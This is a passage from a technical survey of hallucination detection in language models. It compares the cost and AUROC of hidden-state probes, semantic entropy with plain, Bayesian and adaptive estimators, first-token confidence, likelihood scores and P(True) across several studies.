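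For an operator with its own hardware, a detector's cost depends on how long it keeps the hardware busy. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, estimates cost by multiplying running time by a standard rate of $0.79 per hour. The same method works for detectors, as long as running time is measured while the hardware is handling its usual number of simultaneous requests.

### Measured times

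In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. Across 50 answers, generation took 4.33 seconds on average and the probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, less than 0.2% of the generation time. The fastest probe averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens and had an AUROC of 0.744 on the main test set. A more elaborate probe had the best AUROC of the five, 0.858, and took 3.6 milliseconds, about 2 milliseconds longer than the fastest.

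The benchmark by Salehmohamed and colleagues doesn't time any sampling-based detector, so it can't show how much time a probe saves. It also doesn't report generation time without the extraction of hidden states, so the 4.33 seconds includes any slowdown from that step. Their probes take input from 32 layers and up to 96 tokens, about 24 megabytes per answer. Storing this for 15,000 training and test answers takes nearly 400 gigabytes. A linear probe that reads one layer at one token needs only 8 kilobytes per answer.

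*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) timed semantic entropy with Mistral-7B. Each evaluation took 5.9 seconds on average, even though the extra answers were written in parallel. Grouping the answers by meaning took about 1.35 of those seconds. The paper's own detector, which reads attention patterns, took about a ten-thousandth of a second. At $0.79 per hour, 5.9 seconds of computing would cost about 0.13 cents if the hardware did nothing else in that time.

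Overhead percentages are hard to compare between papers because they depend on how long generation takes. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports that its single-pass detector adds 0.0126 seconds to about 0.64 seconds of generation, or 2%. That percentage is at least ten times higher than for Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes, but the added time is less than twice that of their slowest probe.

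The time saved by running stages in parallel also needs measuring. *Grounding Probes* combines the observer model, which takes up to 198 milliseconds, with another detector that takes up to 81. Its reported times assume that the two run in parallel and take only as long as the slower one. When the researchers ran two such stages on separate GPUs in one machine, they took 33% longer than the slower stage alone. If the same applied to the slowest pair, it would take about 263 milliseconds, only slightly less than the 279 it would take to run one after the other.

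### Paying for a probe in advance

Sampling works on a new model immediately, while a probe first needs training data. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues generated one answer for the probe to read and ten more to calculate semantic entropy. With 5,000 questions, that makes 55,000 generations. If the trained probe then saves ten generations per query, it takes 5,500 queries to save as many generations as the training data required. A service with a million queries a day would take about eight minutes to reach that number, but an internal tool with 100 queries a day would take 55 days.

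Sharing the prompt across samples reduces the computation that sampling needs, so the probe takes more queries to make up for its training. For the passage question, each training example uses 720 tokens and each later query saves only 200, so the probe needs 18,000 queries to make up the difference. Both calculations leave out the work of comparing the answers' meanings. Fitting the probe's weights adds very little, since a thousand passes over 5,000 hidden states would use about as much arithmetic as the 8-billion-parameter model needs for eight tokens.

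An accuracy probe needs only one answer per training question, but each answer needs a label. Salehmohamed and colleagues took theirs from a 7-billion-parameter judge model. Processing 600 tokens with a judge of that size uses 8.4 trillion FLOPs, about the same as answering the passage question once. The 5,000 training examples would therefore take as much compute as 10,000 answers, which is less than a semantic entropy probe needs if the model processes the prompt again for every sample. If people labelled the answers instead, at 50 cents each, the 5,000 labels would cost $2,500. If sampling ten extra answers cost 0.1 cents per query, the probe would become cheaper than sampling only after 2.5 million queries. Sampling also needs some labelled answers, to choose an alarm threshold, but usually far fewer.

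The operator pays this cost again when changing the model, because a different model has different hidden states. Salehmohamed and colleagues warn that their probes may not work on other models without new labels and training. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three further models on only 2,000 annotated long answers from each, and their stronger type of probe reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. *FacLens* (2025) describes a probe that reads the hidden states of the question and can transfer between models, which would save part of this expense. Without such a transfer, a probe has to save more than it cost to train before the next model replaces the current one.

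### What "matched cost" can mean

*ICR Probe* (2025) calls the comparison of its single-pass probe with semantic entropy "computationally imbalanced". There are three ways to match the costs, and the choice among them can change which detector does better.

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and adds almost no cost, so the total is 1.0 times the cost of one answer. A sampling-based detector reaches 0.74 at a total of 1.2 times, 0.80 at 1.5 times and 0.84 at 2 times. An equal-budget comparison sets a cost limit and compares the AUROC each detector reaches within it. The probe's AUROC is 0.06 higher at a limit of 1.2, but the sampling-based detector's is 0.04 higher at a limit of 2. Even the result at the higher limit may be unfair to the probe, because it leaves about half the budget unused and the operator could spend that on a larger main model.

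An equal-quality comparison fixes the AUROC and compares cost. At 0.80, sampling costs 50% more than the probe. Ciosek and colleagues also hold AUROC fixed when they report that their improved estimate of semantic entropy needs only 59% of the usual number of samples. That figure counts only samples. Going from ten samples to six reduces the maximum number of pairs to compare from 45 to 15, so the saving on comparisons can be larger. But with a long shared prompt and short answers, the saving in total cost would be much smaller than 41%.

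A frontier comparison tests each detector at several levels of resource use and keeps an option unless another uses fewer resources and performs at least as well. In the example, it keeps the probe at 1.0 and sampling at 2, and drops the two sampling options below 2. The choice between the remaining scores, 0.80 and 0.84, depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. All three comparisons also depend on the unit, so researchers should state whether they matched FLOPs, latency or price.

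Giving each method only one generation is a particularly poor way to test sampling. If that generation is the answer the user receives, there is nothing to compare it with. If it is an extra answer, semantic entropy still cannot use it, because a single sample always forms a single group with probability 1. The entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0 for every question, so all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Ciosek and colleagues got 0.500 for the standard versions of semantic entropy in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets.

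Checking whether the extra answer agrees with the original gives a little more information. If it disagrees for 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the AUROC is (1 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.7. Ciosek and colleagues' own estimate scored between 0.617 and 0.844 with one sample, but only because it also uses the probability the model gave to that sample. With one sample, it is close to a single-pass detector that reads a different answer from the one being checked. With Mistral-Small-24B, the probability of the original answer, which requires no extra answer, scored higher on three of the four datasets.

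## Sampling several answers and what each extra sample adds

With two or more extra answers, a detector can calculate semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues do this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups.

### From ten answers to one score

The first step is to sample ten answers at temperature 1. For each token, the software considers only the 50 most probable candidates, and keeps just enough of the likeliest ones to reach 90% of the probability. This excludes most of the nonsense that a model can occasionally produce at that temperature. A separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1 serves as the model's best answer, and the detector predicts whether it is right.

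Suppose we sample ten answers to the earlier question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six name KRAS G12C (the correct variant), three name KRAS G12D, and one names EGFR, a different protein.

In the second step, an entailment model checks whether two answers imply each other. The check has to run in both directions because one answer may be vaguer than the other. "It targets KRAS G12C" implies "It targets a KRAS protein", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two answers go into separate groups. The program also gives the entailment model the question along with each answer, since a bare "KRAS G12C" isn't a statement and can't imply anything.

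Grouping errors can be trivial or subtle. Ciosek and colleagues found and fixed a problem in the original code, which occasionally put two identical strings into different groups because the entailment model made mistakes. In a harder case, from Farquhar and colleagues' own examples, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The year doesn't imply the day, so the program formed two groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

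The third step computes the entropy, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three entropy terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230. They add up to about 0.898 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.303, if they all had different meanings.

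This version needs only the text of the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues call it discrete semantic entropy. Their main version also uses the probabilities the model gave to the answers. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so they first replace it with a per-token average. They then add up these averages within each group and divide by the total over all groups. The two versions performed about equally well with ten answers.

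Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so it is 0.898 here whether the user receives KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D. Self-consistency would be 0.6 for G12C and 0.3 for G12D.

### What Farquhar and colleagues found with ten answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from three families (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The models answered in one short sentence, about 96 characters on average, and GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference. The researchers withheld the background passages that some datasets provide, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

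Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and its averages for individual model families and sizes stayed between 0.78 and 0.81. Naive entropy, which uses the answers' probabilities without grouping them by meaning, averaged 0.691. Both scores need the same samples, so the difference of about 0.10 comes from the grouping. P(True), in the version that first shows the model its own brainstormed alternatives, averaged 0.698.

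All the main results use ten answers, a number the researchers chose after a separate analysis. In a University of Oxford news release, senior author Yarin Gal called the computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That may well be true of a medical question, but it leaves open whether an operator needs all ten answers.

### Other ways to measure disagreement

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of an answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the method as sampling several outputs and measuring how much they disagree or contradict each other. One version prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports a given sentence, then averages the judgments. In the sotorasib example, four of the ten samples conflict with "KRAS G12C" and seven conflict with "KRAS G12D", so the two answers would get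 risk scores of 0.4 and 0.7, a distinction that semantic entropy can't make.

Adapting semantic entropy to single claims can make it give contradicted and supported claims the same score. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. A claim that all 25 samples contradict therefore gets an entropy of 0, the same as a claim that all 25 support. A detector that averages the contradictions would give the contradicted claim the highest possible risk score.

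EigenScore compares hidden states instead of texts. It takes one hidden state from each sampled answer, usually from a middle layer at the last token, and computes their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread. The eigenvalues measure the spread in separate directions, and the score is the average of their logarithms, with a small constant added to keep the logarithms finite. Answers with similar meanings should have similar hidden states and so a low score. EigenScore avoids the entailment calls, but it still needs the extra answers and also needs access to the model's internals. Its chance-level scores in Aiersilan's experiment resulted from the paired design and are not evidence against it. However, it also performed worse than semantic entropy in the test by Janiak and colleagues with a model judge.

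### Why a few samples give a poor score

Whichever measure a detector uses, it works from a small random sample of the answers the model could give. Suppose the true probabilities of the three meanings in the sotorasib example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a true semantic entropy of 0.898. Two samples either have the same meaning, which gives a score of 0, or different meanings, which gives ln 2, or 0.693. The probability that they have the same meaning is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the score is the lowest possible in 46% of cases, although the model is far from certain.

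More samples make full agreement by luck less likely and allow finer distinctions. Five answers can split into seven different combinations of group sizes, and ten answers into 42. The next table shows the same example as the number of samples grows. Its last column is calculated as if every wrong answer came from a question like this one, and every right answer from a question where 95% of the model's answers have one meaning and 5% have another.

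| Answers drawn | Chance that all agree | Average entropy score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Only the number of samples changes between rows, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.98 is due entirely to noise in the score. On real questions the AUROC levels off much lower, because the model is consistent on some questions it gets wrong and inconsistent on some it gets right, and extra samples can't fix either problem.

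The average score is also too low in every row. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, attributes this to the usual estimates ignoring meanings that the model could have produced but that don't appear in the sample. In the example, the meaning with a probability of 0.1 is missing from two samples 81% of the time and from ten samples 35% of the time. The shortfall is larger for questions with many possible answers. This can change the order of the scores, which is all that AUROC depends on, whereas an equal shortfall on every question would not. With two samples the score can't exceed 0.693, so a question with twenty equally likely answers has the same maximum score as a question with two.

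### Getting more out of each sample

Ciosek and colleagues measured how much each sample adds and built an estimator that needs fewer samples. For each of three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B), they took 1,000 prompts from each of four datasets and generated 100 answers per prompt, 1.2 million in all. They could then test any smaller number of samples by drawing that many at random from the 100 stored answers.

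Their estimator starts from a belief about how probable each of K possible meanings is. The belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every list of K probabilities that add up to 1. Its shape depends on one number per meaning, α + cⱼ, where cⱼ counts the samples with meaning j and α is a small starting value, 0.5 in their experiments. Because α is above zero, a meaning that hasn't appeared yet still counts as possible. The estimate is the average entropy over all these lists, weighted by plausibility:

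E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σⱼ (α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N) × ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

Here N is the number of samples and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With three possible meanings and two samples that agree, the formula gives 0.59 and the plain estimator gives 0. If the two samples disagree, the formula gives 0.78 and the plain estimator gives 0.693. With ten samples in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the two values are closer, at 0.87 and 0.898.

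These estimates are more sensible, but on their own they would not change the AUROC at N = 2, because two samples still allow only two possible scores, and disagreement still gets the higher one. Any improvement at N = 2 has to come from the second part of the method, which uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers.

The probability of a meaning must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the different answers that express it. If the model gives the answer "KRAS G12C" a probability of 0.9, that meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, and with three possible meanings the entropy can't be above 0.39. An answer with a probability of only 0.02 would rule out very little. The estimator discards every list of probabilities that breaks such a limit and averages the entropy over the rest.

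This is also why a single sample is informative. If its probability is close to 1, the entropy must be close to 0. Farquhar and colleagues' main version loses this information because it divides the probabilities by their total, which gives a single answer a share of 1 whatever its original probability. The same happens whenever all the samples agree.

Nobody knows the number of meanings, K, in advance, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 of the 1,000 prompts in each dataset to estimate how often each number occurs, then average their result over the plausible values of K. These prompts need no labels, but an operator who generated 100 answers for each, as the researchers did, would need 20,000 generations before the detector scored its first question. Saving three samples per query would offset those generations after about 6,700 queries.

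The extra arithmetic costs very little. Generating the answers took more than a week on one A100, a data-centre GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor. These are the results for Llama-2 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, from the remaining 800 prompts:

| Samples (N) | AUROC, plain estimator | AUROC, Bayesian estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.688 |
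| 2 | 0.670 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| 8 | 0.761 | 0.778 |

The second sample raises the plain estimator's score by 0.170, the next three by about 0.021 each, and the three after that by about 0.009 each. The Bayesian estimator starts higher and gains less from each sample. It scores slightly higher with two samples than the plain estimator does with five, and slightly higher with five than the plain estimator does with eight. The likelihood of a single low-temperature answer, which needs no extra samples, scored 0.594. Weighting the groups by probability, as in Farquhar and colleagues' main version, scored at most 0.675 with two samples, hardly better than plain counting.

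The other three datasets show the same pattern for Llama-2. Across all four, the Bayesian estimator led by 0.07 to 0.11 with two samples, 0.02 to 0.03 with five, and 0.006 to 0.017 with eight. As samples accumulate, the counts become reliable and the extra assumptions matter less.

The small leads at eight samples are hard to trust. Ciosek and colleagues give error bars of about 0.01 or less for most of these scores, but they also give ±0.000 for the single-answer likelihood. The bars therefore reflect variation in which answers were drawn and leave out variation from the choice of questions. With 800 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.017. Part of that error cancels when two detectors score the same questions, so a lead of 0.07 can be trusted, but one of 0.006 could be chance.

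The labels are another weakness. The researchers counted an answer as right if its word-overlap F1 with the reference was above 0.5, which tends to mark long answers wrong. The Bayesian estimator uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with length, so it may also be biased against long answers, which would make it look better than it is. The likelihood baseline depends on length in the same way and still did badly, which suggests that the effect isn't large. Repeating the evaluation with several model judges would show how much the bias matters.

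Ciosek and colleagues report that, averaged over the datasets, their estimator reaches the same AUROC as the original with 41% fewer samples. It therefore needs 59% as many, the figure mentioned earlier, though the abstract in the journal listing gives 53%.

### Spending samples on the uncertain questions

A fixed budget draws ten samples whether the model answers a question identically every time or differently every time. Ciosek and colleagues also tested an adaptive budget. After each sample, the program recalculates the variance of the belief about the entropy and stops once it falls below a chosen threshold, γ. The variance is high when quite different values of the entropy are still plausible. A higher threshold means fewer samples and a rougher estimate.

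The program can stop after one sample if the first answer has a probability of 0.95, because the entropy must be low. If that probability is 0.02, the entropy could be almost anything, so the program draws more samples. The operator sets γ to get the desired average number of samples. Ciosek and colleagues found that the adaptive version generally did better than a fixed budget when both used the same average number of samples.

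Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, kept the Dirichlet belief, the limits from answer probabilities and the stopping rule, but they estimated the number of meanings from the token probabilities of the first answer, so their method doesn't need a set of training prompts. The estimate gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning.

It also steers later samples towards new meanings. The program takes an existing answer, finds the tokens whose removal would change the meaning most, replaces one with another likely token, and has the model continue from there. In "KRAS G12C", for example, it might replace "C" with "D". These forced changes would exaggerate the disagreement between answers, so the program weights each new answer by the probability the model gave the replacement token.

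Sun and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 24 billion parameters on four datasets. Averaged over these 12 combinations, the results were:

| Average samples per question | AUROC, plain semantic entropy | AUROC, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The adaptive method with two samples matches plain semantic entropy with five. Sun and colleagues themselves claim a smaller reduction, to about half the samples for comparable quality when the budget is low.

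They also tested the method with parts removed, using Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. With an average of two samples, the full method had an AUROC of 0.855. Using the same number of samples for every question lowered it to 0.798, and also removing the Bayesian estimate lowered it to 0.759. So more than half of the gain came from varying the number of samples per question. Removing only the steering towards new meanings gave 0.823. These differences were all smaller at five samples.

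The saving comes from easy questions, which need fewer samples. With an average budget of five samples, many questions in CoQA, where the model answers from a passage it has just read, needed only one or two. Most questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, used close to the full budget. An operator should therefore save more if its users mostly ask easy questions.

The absolute scores are probably too high, because Sun and colleagues drew three answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if any of the three was wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a user who asks once gets a wrong answer 30% of the time, but the chance of at least one wrong answer in three is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Under this rule, disagreement is almost proof of a hallucination, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be right. The rule therefore favours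 every sampling-based detector, and it may give the largest advantage to the one that measures disagreement most precisely.

Some of the tests also had very few right answers. Under the same rule, 98.5% of Llama-2's SimpleQA questions counted as hallucinated, so the AUROC for that combination depends on the remaining 1.5%. The study also doesn't compare against Ciosek and colleagues' estimator, the closest competing method, and the ablation with a fixed budget and a Bayesian estimate is only a rough substitute for that comparison.

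Counting samples also leaves out some of the computation in adaptive sampling. To find the important tokens, the program compares the answer with copies that each lack one token, so a 20-token answer needs 20 comparisons. With a model about the size of DeBERTa-large, these comparisons could take as much compute as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write the answer, or twice as much. Sun and colleagues treat all computation beyond the sampling itself as negligible, which may be true for large models but less so for small ones.

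The adaptive rule also adds delay, because it has to wait for each sample before deciding whether to draw another. With a fixed number of samples, the server can write all the answers in parallel. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer on one idle GPU, writing five answers in parallel takes about 0.1 seconds, and writing them one after another takes about 0.5. Drawing two or three at a time would be a reasonable compromise, though it would save fewer samples.

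### Which version of sampling to compare with

Many comparisons still use the original estimator with a fixed number of samples. For example, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026) uses plain counting over 25 samples. This approach does little harm when testing whether sampling can detect a certain kind of error, because the choice of estimator hardly matters with that many samples, but it can change the result of a cost comparison.

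Suppose a new single-pass detector has an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA with Llama-2. That is higher than plain semantic entropy achieves with two samples (0.670) or three (0.706), and semantic entropy seems to need four to overtake it. The Bayesian estimator already does better with two samples (0.737). The usual test at N = 10 would show that sampling is more accurate, but it would make this advantage appear to require ten extra answers when the Bayesian estimator needs only two.

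A fair comparison should therefore test sampling at several sample counts and use the best available estimator for each. The Bayesian estimators need the probability of each sampled answer, so an operator whose API returns only text has to use plain counting, which requires more samples.

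## Reading confidence from one answer without training

A detector can turn the token probabilities of a single answer into a risk score without drawing more answers or training a probe. It can also prompt the model to judge its own answer. The main versions differ in what they need from the model:

| Signal | What it measures | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | probability of the whole answer | probability of each token in the answer |
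| Length-normalized likelihood | average probability per token | the same |
| Token entropy | spread of the probabilities at each token | probabilities of the alternatives as well |
| First-token confidence | the same spread, at the first token only | probabilities of the alternatives at one token |
| P(True), single-pass form | probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | a follow-up prompt and one token probability |
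| Verbalized confidence | a number the model writes | a follow-up prompt or a longer answer |

Only verbalized confidence works through an API that returns nothing but text.

### The probability of the whole answer

Sequence likelihood is the product of the token probabilities:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of tokens, and each probability is conditional on the question and the earlier tokens. Papers usually report the negative logarithm of this product, which gives the same ranking of answers by confidence.

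An answer's likelihood, the product of its token probabilities, depends heavily on length. Suppose a model wrongly writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five tokens and 0.4 for "Sydney". The likelihood is 0.38. A correct answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a likelihood of 0.36, so it looks slightly riskier than the wrong one.

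Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean, p(answer)^(1/T). Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean. The 20-token answer then scores 0.95 and the sentence about Sydney scores 0.85, which is the right order. But a correct one-token answer with a probability of 0.7 scores lower than the sentence about Sydney, because the sentence's five easy tokens offset the low probability of the one that matters. The plain product ranks those two correctly. Neither version is reliable when answers vary a lot in length, but an operator can avoid much of the problem by prompting for answers of a few words.

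Token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model could have written instead. At each position it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over the vocabulary, and a detector usually averages it over the answer. This is the formula for semantic entropy applied to tokens instead of meanings, so token entropy also rises when the model is only choosing between two ways of saying the same thing.

It would be natural to see likelihood as a cheap substitute for the entropy of many samples. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter argued in 2024, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, that it has an equally good theoretical basis. Their argument uses scoring rules, which set a penalty for each prediction once the outcome is known. Suppose the right answer really does follow the model's own probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the lowest penalty the model can expect is the entropy of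 the whole distribution, which takes many samples to estimate. Under the zero-one rule, which charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best choice is the most likely answer, and the expected penalty is

1 − p(most likely answer)

The likelihood score needs the probability of only one answer, and it can rank questions differently from entropy. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each on one question, and on another gives one answer 0.6 and forty others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.69 for the first question and 2.15 for the second, so the second is much riskier by that score. But if the probabilities are accurate, the model's top answer is wrong 50% of the time on the first question and only 40% on the second. Likelihood therefore gives the better ranking here, because a detector has to predict whether the answer is wrong.

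Finding the most likely answer exactly would take an enormous search, so the method uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. This can miss the most likely answer. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and A has ten equally likely continuations while B has just one, greedy decoding finds an answer with probability 0.06 and misses one with probability 0.4.

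The argument also concerns an answer's exact wording, but users care about its meaning. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It's Paris", that meaning has a total probability of 0.9, but the likelihood of the best answer is only 0.5. Semantic entropy groups the two answers because they mean the same thing, whereas the likelihood of one string leaves out the other wording.

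### What the first token can reveal

Gabriel and Wang reduce the answer to a single token. Their detector takes the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and a literal "Answer:". It keeps the 100 most probable candidates for that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln K

where H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities and K is 100. The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It isn't the probability of being right. With two equally likely candidates it is 0.85, and with ten it is 0.5, so an operator has to choose the alarm threshold from labelled answers.

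They tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible, with no background documents. For comparison, they drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7 and measured self-consistency by meaning, which they call semantic agreement. For verbalized confidence, they gave the model the question and its answer in a separate prompt and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-14B judged the answers against references.

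| Questions | Model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement, ten samples | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
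| Mean AUROC | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

Semantic agreement needs eleven generations and first-token confidence needs one, although sharing the prompt narrows the gap in computation. First-token confidence still had the higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the lead was statistically significant in three of them in a paired bootstrap. The lead averaged 0.027, but it would be about 0.018 without Mistral on PopQA. Gabriel and Wang describe first-token confidence as matching semantic agreement rather than beating it.

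One token can match ten whole answers because, when the answer is a name, the first token often settles which name it will be. Drawing ten answers then indirectly estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. One of the less compute-intensive baselines shows this fairly clearly. It checks only whether the first word of each sample matches the first word of the greedy answer, and its mean AUROC was 0.752. First-token confidence uses almost the same part of the answer but reads the probabilities directly, and it reached 0.820. The temperature also differs between the two, so sampling noise may not explain the whole gap.

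The same noise may limit semantic agreement. With ten samples, it can take only eleven values between 0 and 1, so many questions get the same score. A better estimator, like the one Ciosek and colleagues developed, could narrow or even reverse the small gaps in the table. Grouping answers by meaning contributed almost nothing here, since agreement by exact wording averaged 0.791. For answers of a few words, an operator who samples could probably skip the entailment model.

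Gabriel and Wang combined the two scores in a logistic regression to see whether the ten samples contain information that the first token doesn't. The combination had an AUROC 0.021 higher on average than first-token confidence alone. The gain was largest, at 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the two scores were also least correlated. An operator who already has the first-token score would therefore gain about 0.02 by generating and comparing ten samples, at least on questions like these.

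### When the first token carries no signal

The method fails if the uncertainty comes later in the answer. In the sotorasib example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" begin with the same tokens, so the first-token confidence can be close to 1 whichever one the model writes. The same problem affects the names of people who share a first name, and years in the same century. First-token confidence can also be too low when one answer has several common names. A model may put nearly all its probability on one country but split it among the first tokens "Britain", "UK" and "United", so a correct answer gets low confidence.

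Formulaic openings are a more serious problem because they can affect nearly every answer. If a model begins with "The capital of Australia is", the first token is "The", which gives no information about the capital. The detector skips "Answer:" but not phrases like this, so it depends on the instruction to be brief to prevent them. Long answers contain many separate facts, and the first token can't represent all of them.

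The smaller lead on TriviaQA (0.016, against 0.036 on PopQA) may be an early sign of this. Gabriel and Wang suggest that TriviaQA's longer and more varied answers give sampling more information to use. They also checked whether the score merely reflected answer length. On PopQA, the correlation with length nearly vanished once they controlled for whether the answer was right. On TriviaQA, longer answers still tended to get lower confidence for Llama and Mistral, with a correlation of about −0.18.

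Confident errors defeat first-token confidence just as they defeat sampling, since both depend on the same probabilities.

### The same signals on other models

Gabriel and Wang did not test sequence likelihood or P(True), so their results don't show whether the first token is better than the rest of the answer. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, did test both, along with 14 other methods, on models that answered directly without writing out any reasoning. These are AUROCs on TriviaQA for four small open models:

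| Detector | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.694 | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.590 |
| P(True), single-pass form | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.833 |

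Whether sampling or likelihood scores higher depends on the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, the sampling method SelfCheckGPT scores 0.796, against 0.618 for likelihood. Likelihood leads by 0.111 on Qwen3-4B. The error bars are 0.01 or less, so chance can't account for either result.

The length of the answers might explain the Llama models' poor scores for both likelihood and perplexity. The same results include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the share of answers that were right. Both are 0.29 for Llama-3.2-1B's sequence likelihoods, as we would expect if nearly all the likelihoods were close to 0 and about 29% of the answers were right. A bare name rarely has a likelihood that low, so the Llama models probably wrote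 full sentences or carried on after the answer. The extra text would dominate the product of token probabilities used for likelihood and dilute the average used for perplexity. The Qwen3 models' figures don't show this pattern.

If this explanation is right, SelfCheckGPT's large advantage comes partly from wordy answers, and a stricter prompt or a rule that cuts the answer off after the first line would shrink it. Ou and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't give the number of samples in their description of the experiment, so we can't tell how much extra compute the gap of 0.178 required. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a single-pass score that works on one model will work on another. The likelihood scores in Ciosek and colleagues' experiments varied between models in the same way.

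Ou and colleagues also ranked the methods by their average performance on seven measures. Sequence likelihood was the best single-pass method when the models answered directly, but it dropped ten places when the models wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers guess that variation in the length and style of the reasoning adds noise to token-level scores.

### Prompting the model to judge its own answer

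P(True) scores an answer by the probability of the verdict "true" rather than the probability of the answer itself. Because the verdict is always the same word, the answer's length and phrasing have no direct effect on the score. The single-pass form adds only a few dozen tokens when the model gives its verdict in the same conversation as the answer.

The form that Farquhar and colleagues used puts brainstormed alternatives in the prompt, so it should count as a sampling-based detector in comparisons. For the earlier passage question, the model has to write 200 more tokens to produce ten alternatives and then read them back. This takes about 1.8 times the computation of one answer in total, roughly the same as semantic entropy with ten samples. It also did worse than semantic entropy in their tests, so there is little reason to choose it.

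The single-pass form takes much less compute, but its quality varies widely between models. For Qwen3-4B it had the highest AUROC of all 16 methods on TriviaQA, while for the two Llama models it was close to guessing. Ou and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the models can evaluate themselves. Gabriel and Wang found a similar divide for verbalized confidence, which reached 0.77 to 0.78 with Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.61 to 0.63 with Llama-3.1-8B. The judge in that experiment was also a Qwen model, which might have raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores a little.

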